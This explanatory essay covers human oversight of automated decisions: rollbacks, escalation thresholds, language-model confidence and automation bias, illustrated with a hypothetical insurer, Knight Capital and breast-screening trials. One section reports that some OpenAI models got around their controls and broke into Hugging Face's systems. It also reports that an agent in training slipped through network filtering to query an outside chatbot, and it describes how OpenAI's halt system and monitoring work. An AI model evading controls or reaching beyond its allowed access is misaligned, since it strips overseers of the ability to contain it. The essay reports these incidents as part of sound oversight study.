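Without a limit on automatic corrections, software could keep switching between two versions that both trigger the alarm. The insurer can allow one automatic rollback and require a person to decide what happens after the next alarm.

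### One alarm at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's audit of Monday's decisions finds 14 errors in 500, which is normal. At midnight, a new version of the system takes over. By noon on Tuesday, it has decided 5,000 claims and refused 1,150 of them, where the insurer would normally expect about 1,000. The difference is too large to be chance, and the alarm goes off. The software then does the following:

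1. It runs the morning's 5,000 claims through the earlier version, which refuses 1,000. Weaker claims after a storm would have raised refusals in both versions, so the new release is the likely cause.
2. It directs all new claims to the earlier version and blocks any further automatic switch.
3. It holds every unsent refusal made since the last good audit. The insurer posts refusals at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so 575 are still waiting and 575 have gone out.
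4. It notifies the engineer on call, the claims manager and the reviewers, and gives them the figures, the version numbers and a list of all 1,150 refusals.

The rollback affects only claims that arrive after noon. It does not help a traveller whose claim the insurer refused at 6 a.m., and she may never complain. The insurer has to find the earlier decisions, reopen them and compensate the people it wrongly refused.

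To find the wrongly refused claims, the insurer needs a record of which version decided each claim and what information that version used. Reviewers can start with the 150 claims that only the new version refused. They should then check the 1,000 that both versions refused, because the two may share mistakes. At six minutes each, all 1,150 checks take 115 hours, or 72% of the reviewers' capacity for a day, and cost €6,900. The insurer then pays the valid claims and may add interest or cover costs caused by the delay. Wrong approvals need a separate search, and recovering a €200 payment may cost more than it brings in.

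The last good audit is a practical place to start the search, but it may have missed a fault that affects only one small airline. If reviewers find such a fault, they should check when it began and, if it predates the audit, reopen claims from before the audit too.

Money can repair most wrong decisions about flight delays, but not a mortgage refusal that made the applicant lose a house. If the lender has told other companies about the refusal, it also has to get their records corrected.

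### How automatic correction does harm

False alarms do more harm when they trigger an action. If the insurer watched 100 unrelated figures and any of them could trigger a rollback, it would risk a needless rollback about 90 times a year.

A rollback can also remove an update that the organisation needs. For example, the insurer might release a new version to comply with the court ruling on strikes. Payments would then rise, triggering an alarm and an automatic return to the earlier version, which unlawfully refuses some claims. Comparing the two versions would show that the release caused the rise, but not which version was right. Releasing legal and security changes separately from other improvements makes it easier to undo one without losing the other.

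Automatic retraining can make errors permanent. Jönsson and colleagues use a five-level scale from Microsoft to rate how well organisations manage machine learning. At the top level, a fully automated system continually retrains its models. If the insurer did this with its own past decisions, it might treat every uncorrected decision as right. Suppose checks stop 100 of the 300 wrong decisions each day. The other 200 would enter the training data as correct examples, adding 6,000 errors a month. The retrained model may repeat those errors and still score well when the insurer tests it against the same records. A better test would use the random audits, which provide about 15,000 fully checked decisions a month.

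### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

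Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the same on/off marker. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

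The failure unfolded as follows, in New York time:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began emailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Orders with the reused marker activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account.
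- **The next 45 minutes.** Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** The orders stopped. In response to 212 customer orders, the router had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

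Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have halted the router almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. The screen did not show the limits, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

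Removing the new code was in effect a rollback, but the earlier version was not safe. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the failure. It also criticised Knight's response to an incident in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

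### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built a central way to halt its research models after two incidents in 2026. In July, several of its models got around their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for the most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

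The second incident came on 20 September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in training used a gap in network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule called for pausing the run about two hours before staff ended it.

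In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that uses a model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the halt works:

1. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
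2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores permissions instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the halt works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

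If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this "failing closed". It prevents a fault in the halt system from leaving a model running without one, but an outage also interrupts work that was going well. Such interruptions are easier to accept in research than in a service that patients or customers depend on. The arrangement covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public services have separate shutdown procedures.

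The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system decides to halt a job. In September, 15 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and a staff member's acknowledgement of the alert. If that person had been able to use Control Room immediately, the agent would have had access for about 16 minutes instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The questions it had already sent would still have reached the chatbot.

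## When should a case go to a person?

A central halt stops every case, which is a poor remedy for a system that is right 97% of the time. To catch individual errors, an organisation can escalate some cases to a person. Reviewers' time is limited, so the organisation has to choose which cases to escalate. It can choose them by what is at stake, by how uncertain the system's output is, or by how much a review is likely to improve the result.

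These methods can select different cases. Suppose the hypothetical insurer receives three claims. The first is for a missed cruise, where a wrong decision would cost €1,500 but the chance of an error is 1%. The second is for a €30 airport meal, with a 40% chance of an error. The third is for a €400 hotel bill, with a 15% chance. An insurer that selects by stakes would review the cruise claim, and one that selects by uncertainty would review the meal claim. Reviewing the hotel claim would probably do the most good.

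### Choosing by stakes

An organisation can choose cases for human review by their stakes, naming categories that a person must always see, such as all refusals or all payments above €1,000. The law sometimes requires this. The method is easy to explain and does not depend on the system's estimate of its own errors. *AI Guidance Organisational integration is key*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators that human review matters most at "points of consequence", such as licensing, enforcement and any decision that someone may appeal. It considers AI better suited to tasks like checking whether an application is complete. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends setting oversight requirements separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar. For example, the same document reader might sort invoices in one office and disability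 claims in another.

Selecting cases by their stakes does not help reviewers find errors. The insurer refuses about 2,000 claims a day, and its reviewers have time for 1,100 escalated cases. If refusals are wrong as often as other decisions, a reviewer has to read 33 of them, on average, to come across one error. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when the system they watch rarely fails, so reviewers may also miss more errors when most of the refusals they read are correct.

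### Chow's reject rule

The practice of sending cases to a person when the system is uncertain is older than language models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes essay-marking software that has long sent low-confidence scores to human markers. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out in theory when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed.

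*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which a right answer has a cost of 0, a wrong answer has a cost of 1, and declining to answer has a fixed cost, *d*. The system should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − *d*. At the insurer, a €6 review and a €200 error make *d* equal to 0.03, so the system should pass on every claim it is less than 97% sure about. The rule makes sense only if *d* is below 0.5, because tossing a coin on a yes-or-no decision has an average cost of 0.5.

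*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models: one minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. The model assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

### A rule for imperfect reviewers

The insurer can drop that assumption. Let *p* be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *r* the cost of a review. Let *c* be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

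Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the insurer pays *r*, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and adds the ones that the reviewer creates. A review is worthwhile when:

p·L > r + p·(1 − c)·L + (1 − p)·f·L

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves the rule:

p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·L

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs, including the damage it does. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

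p > (r/L + f) / (c + f)

For a €200 claim and a €6 review, the threshold depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Share of errors caught | Share of right decisions spoiled | Escalate when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | About 8% |
| 15% | 0% | 20% |

An insurer that has not measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore does not know its threshold for review. If it assumes they catch every error when they catch only 15%, it will pay to review every claim with a 3% to 20% chance of error, and lose money on those reviews on average.

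With a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly changes 1% of right decisions, checking the hotel claim gains about €21 on average, while checking the meal claim roughly breaks even. Checking the cruise claim loses about €13, because a 1% chance of wrongly changing a right decision worth €1,500 outweighs the small chance of correcting a wrong one. Higher stakes lower the threshold, but with this reviewer it never falls below about 2%, however large the claim. For very large claims, improving the review with more time or a second reader makes more sense than sending more of them through the ordinary review.

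*L* should include harm that doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts, such as the traveller's hardship. If this raises *L* for a wrong refusal to €400, the threshold for refusals falls from 8% to 5%. This accounts for the stakes without sending every refusal to a person.

### When the person does worse than the system

The rule so far uses one catch rate for all cases, but reviewers are better at some than at others. Suppose the system has 70% confidence in its decision on a claim that depends on a Hungarian medical certificate. The reviewer cannot read Hungarian and would be right 60% of the time, so escalating the claim makes a correct decision less likely. On a claim about a rebooked flight, the system has 90% confidence, but a reviewer who phones the airline would be right 99% of the time. That nine-point improvement is worth €18 on a €200 claim, three times the cost of the review. An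 insurer that considered only the system's uncertainty would escalate the medical claim before the flight claim.

*Learning to defer* trains a system to make this comparison. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that decides cases together with a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert handles each one. The training data must include the right answer and the expert's decision for each past case. Deferral becomes an extra option beside "pay" and "refuse", and the training rewards it on cases that the expert got right. Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, whereas here the penalty depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong. If consulting the expert carries no penalty of its own and all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely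 to be right as the classifier.

Joint training also changes what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and an expert who judges the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and may fit neither. One trained to take the expert into account can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. The insurer could not hand most of its 10,000 daily claims to twenty people, so it would have to add a penalty for each deferral and raise it until they could handle the claims they received.

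The method needs reliable records of how reviewers perform. Mozannar and Sontag simulated some of the experts in their tests, including the chest X-ray readers. Real reviewers join, leave and improve, and the rejector would need retraining when they do.

### Room for 1,100 cases

Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch half the errors and spoil 1% of right decisions, and its claims, all worth €200, fall into four groups:

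| Chance of error | Claims a day | Wrong decisions | Average gain from reviewing a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 90 | €22.60 |
| 12% | 800 | 96 | €4.24 |
| 9% | 1,000 | 90 | €1.18 |
| 0.3% | 7,900 | 24 | −€7.69 |

The 8% threshold would send 2,100 claims to reviewers who have time for only 1,100. The insurer should have them check the claims where review gains the most, here those with a 30% or 12% chance of error, which in effect raises the threshold above 9%. Leaving out the 1,000 claims with a 9% chance of error forgoes €1,180 a day in savings, so hiring another 12 or 13 reviewers would save slightly more than it costs. If some claims take longer to check, the insurer should rank claims by gain per minute of review.

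Some systems escalate a fixed share of cases, which Hendrickx and colleagues list as one way to set a threshold. This keeps the workload steady, but if a fault made half the claims doubtful one day, reviewers would still receive only their usual 1,100. On an easy day, they would receive some claims that were not worth checking.

Filling every minute of the reviewers' day also causes long waits, because cases do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and an average check of six minutes, a case waits 24 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. At 95%, it waits almost two hours. A team of twenty sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but these would also grow steeply as spare time disappeared.

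Managers may respond by asking reviewers to work faster. If reviewers took three minutes per claim instead of six, they could read all 2,100 claims above the threshold. But if rushing halved their catch rate to 25%, they would stop 69 errors, compared with 93 when they read only 1,100 claims at six minutes each. When someone misses an alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the organisation let the burden of alerts grow, as well as why that person failed to act.

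### Can a language model's confidence choose the cases?

All these calculations depend on *p*, which someone has to estimate. The easiest method is to prompt the language model for its confidence in each decision. These confidence levels must be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the decisions given 80% confidence are right. They must also be higher for decisions that are more likely to be right. If the insurer's system reported 97% confidence in every claim decision and 97% of them were right, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which claims to review.

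*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34%, but they were right about 10% of the time. An insurer that used such confidence figures to decide which claims to escalate would escalate too few difficult claims and too many easy ones.

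Newer models are better calibrated on some tests. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading July models were nearly calibrated. Still, the July leaders' confidence was at most about 12 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and two were better calibrated than its human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better, so an organisation cannot infer calibration from a model's accuracy or release date.

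The evidence on using a model's stated confidence to choose which cases go to a person is less encouraging. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,953 answers from models that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Right answers received higher stated confidence than wrong ones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the confidence scores to match measured accuracy cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 points to as little as one, but raised the 61% figure only to 64%. This adjustment, called recalibration, can correct a model that is too sure of everything, but it adds little information about which answers are wrong.

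Sánchez (2026) used material closer to an insurer's work in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, which tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. The models were 83% to 89% accurate when they received only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% accurate when they had to find those documents among many others. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In a smaller case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether an answer was correct for five of six models.

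Part of the trouble may be that models favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from a user, whether or not it was right. A separate checker avoids this. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time, and 81% of the time for 13 models whose answers it was not trained on. The tests used benchmark questions with known answers, so the insurer would have to test such a checker on its own claims.

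Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, measured how much money better estimates save in content moderation. Their predictor combines the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it reports that the evidence or the policy is unclear. In a test of about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, accepting every decision cost $127. Escalating by the best of three standard uncertainty measures cost $132, because it sent 331 items to people, many of them needlessly. The combined predictor sent 148 and cut the cost to $38. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error they see. The savings were smaller on a set of videos in 12 languages, and some models showed none. Removing stated confidence from the predictor raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so stated confidence is worth including as one signal among several.

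Asking the model whether to escalate is riskier than asking how confident it is, because the model then also sets the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, and estimated how accurate each had to be before it would usually act without a person. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. A different model, trained to compare the costs, chose almost perfectly when given an accuracy figure for each type of case. Without that figure, it made one up, and 84% of its choices were right. The insurer can compare the costs in ordinary software and focus on estimating *p*.

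A single threshold may also treat groups differently. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that the same threshold sent more cases for human review in some languages than in others, so speakers of the languages with more reviews could wait longer. An organisation can set a separate threshold for each language, but before it lowers one, it should measure how many errors would then get through.

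### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

The main objection to escalating by estimated risk is that the worst errors may look safe, because a system can be wrong with high confidence, particularly on cases unlike those it was trained on. Hendrickx and colleagues separate *ambiguity*, where similar past cases had different answers or the model is too simple to tell them apart, from *novelty*, where a case differs greatly from the training data. A low confidence score can reveal ambiguity, but novelty often needs a separate filter, which compares each new case with the training data and can run before the system makes a decision. The insurer could escalate a claim if either check flags it.

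Even a novelty filter misses cases that look ordinary. Suppose an airline renumbers its flights, and the system looks up the wrong ones. It wrongly refuses 40 claims a day with 99% confidence, so a confidence check doesn't flag them. The novelty filter doesn't flag them either, because the airline, dates and amounts are all familiar.

Triggers that do not use confidence can catch some of these errors, but someone has to think of each trigger in advance. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that passes an application to a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The insurer could escalate any refusal where the traveller's boarding pass and the flight record do not match.

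Random audits help somewhat because they include claims the system decides with high confidence. The insurer's daily audit of 500 would contain about two of the 40 wrong refusals. Two extra errors would not set off its alarm, although an auditor who saw both might notice that they involved the same airline. The other 38 travellers would still receive their refusals. Audits are more useful for testing the estimates behind the escalation rule. In a month, they would cover nearly 12,000 claims from the group with an estimated error rate of 0.3%, easily enough to reveal a true rate of 1%. The escalated cases cannot provide this check because they exclude the high-confidence claims.

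On this evidence, expected benefit is the best basis for most escalations, provided the insurer estimates *p* from measured results. The insurer should also reserve some review places for cases where money could not undo the harm, however confident the system is, and continue its random audits.

### What a handover needs

A person can take over a case only if the system has a mechanism for passing it on. The EDPS notes that without one, a system may detect its own uncertainty and carry on anyway. The reviewer also has to understand the case quickly, which depends on the information sent with it.

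Suppose the insurer's policy pays for delays of three hours or more. The flight record shows a delay of 2 hours 50 minutes, but the traveller has a letter from the airline saying 3 hours 10 minutes. The reviewer's screen should show the reason for the escalation, the relevant policy clause and both documents with the conflicting times marked. It should also offer options besides "approve" and "reject", because the reviewer may need to ask the airline or consult a senior colleague.

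The screen should initially hide the system's recommendation. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, which makes it easier to detect when they are just following it. The EDPS also wants systems to provide confidence scores, which the insurer can show with the recommendation after the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

The reason for an escalation can determine who receives it. Bachar and colleagues' system sends cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and cases the policy does not cover to the people who maintain it. If 50 flight delay claims a week are escalated because the policy does not say whether a delay ends at landing or when the doors open, rewriting one clause would avoid those 50 reviews a week.

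Each case also needs a deadline, which should depend on how soon waiting becomes harmful. The insurer might allow 24 hours for an ordinary claim, then pass it to a second named reviewer. After 48 hours, it might pass the claim to the claims manager and tell the traveller about the delay. A few hours is too long for someone stranded at an airport tonight, so the insurer could automatically advance the price of a hotel room and settle the rest later.

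If nobody answers, the claim should stay undecided or move to a less harmful default that the insurer chose in advance. The system's original decision should not take effect just because time ran out, since refusals would then be most likely to go out unread on the busiest days. The insurer should count missed deadlines and treat a rising number as a sign that it has too few reviewers or escalates too many claims.

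## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

The value of sending a case to a person depends on how many errors that person catches, which has varied widely between experiments. In some, people who saw an AI system's answer corrected most of its mistakes. In others, their corrections made the results less accurate than if they had accepted every answer. People tend to do better when they can check the output against something else, such as a document the system has not read or the part of an image that the system marked.

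### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

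The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One study in the review used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
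| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Of every 100 bird pictures, the AI got 27 wrong, and the people must have corrected at least 17 of those to reach 90% accuracy. Of every 100 hotel reviews, they changed at least four of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

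The hypothetical insurer's system is right 97% of the time, so it is closer to the hotel review example than the bird example. Suppose reviewers checked all 10,000 claims, caught 60% of the 300 errors and wrongly changed 3% of the correct decisions. They would fix 180 errors and introduce 291 new ones. Sending reviewers only the doubtful claims would avoid most of the new errors.

A successor to the review covers generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. As in the first review, combinations of people and AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations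 did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

Both reviews average results from very different tasks, and those results vary widely. They also measure overall performance, so they do not show how many of the AI's errors people stopped.

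### When the suggestion is wrong

Experiments that deliberately include errors come closer to measuring how often reviewers catch them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

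| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In one study, even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. José Daniel Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cautions against applying these results to hospitals. The study's researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong in the main set, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The study also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

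Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced doctors judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors judged 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. With so few doctors, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

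A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An insurer's reviewers could make the same mistake if their screen highlights suspicious documents, because they may skim the rest.

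Some of this bias has little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. Telling reviewers to distrust computers would therefore address only part of the problem, because people tend to take advice when they are unsure.

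### Correcting a discriminatory system

Many organisations also expect reviewers to notice when a system treats a group unfairly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an online experiment that tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

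First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted performance from personal details. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left both out. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, with help from one model or neither. They earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well. The researchers told them whether their model might lead them to discriminate.

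The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce their nationality bias.

Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher overall, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following either model would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic model's grades still changed enough choices to turn a preference for women into a preference for men, so frequent disagreement with a system does not ensure that people catch its errors.

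The study's design made correction unlikely. The professionals saw the same six characteristics as the model, so they had no independent evidence about an applicant, and the payments gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory grades. Real employers may create a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

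### Breast screening with AI

Large trials of breast screening have had much more favourable results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software scored each examination in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

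Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Some of the extra cancers could have been harmless, so the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), also counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc reported a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial established that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

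MASAI tested the whole screening process, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the software. It also did not measure deaths or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the randomised evidence for higher detection comes from one trial, in one country and with one AI system. Non-randomised comparisons in ordinary screening programmes also found higher detection. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

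In a 2026 trial, software cleared low-risk examinations without any human reading them. Cancer.fr reports that this reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but also increased the number of women called back for more tests by 15%.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Radiologists took part in both the mammogram experiment and MASAI, so the profession alone cannot explain the difference. Sánchez proposes that the form of the output matters. In breast screening and colonoscopy, the software marks a place on an image, and the doctor can check it by looking there. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of colonoscopies with such prompts and 40% without them.

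An AI's output is harder to check when it is a conclusion. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access may have helped so little because checking GPT-4's diagnosis took much the same reasoning as working without it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the physicians' prompts and their attachment to a first impression could also have played a part.

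Reviewers also seem more likely to catch errors when they have information the system lacks. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous applications. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because she was on parental leave. If the system has only the income figure, the officer can correct its mistake even without being better at predicting defaults in general. A colleague who sees only the same figure and a recommended refusal has little reason to disagree. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews similarly saw their value in assessing an applicant's particular situation.

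Reviewers may be more useful doing a separate part of the task than repeating the system's work. The insurer's system could compare flight times while a reviewer decides whether a traveller's letter from the airline is genuine. Researchers have rarely tested such arrangements. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

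### Rare errors, haste and fear of blame

The insurer's reviewers seldom see an error, which is one of the conditions that experiments lasting an hour or two don't reproduce. A random batch of 80 claims, a day's work for one reviewer, contains two or three errors. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 97% of the time and may never find out what she missed. Selecting doubtful claims for review helps here too. Among the 1,100 claims with the largest expected gains, about one in six is wrong, which gives her more reason to keep looking.

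High agreement between people and a system is therefore hard to interpret. VioGén is a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. A perfect reviewer of the insurer's claims would agree with the system in 97% of cases. To judge whether the officers catch VioGén's errors, the auditors would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

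Haste also makes it harder to look for contrary evidence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers did not measure how many marking errors the groups caught. Managers can create the same pressure with targets. The EDPS reports that staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019, passed many debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

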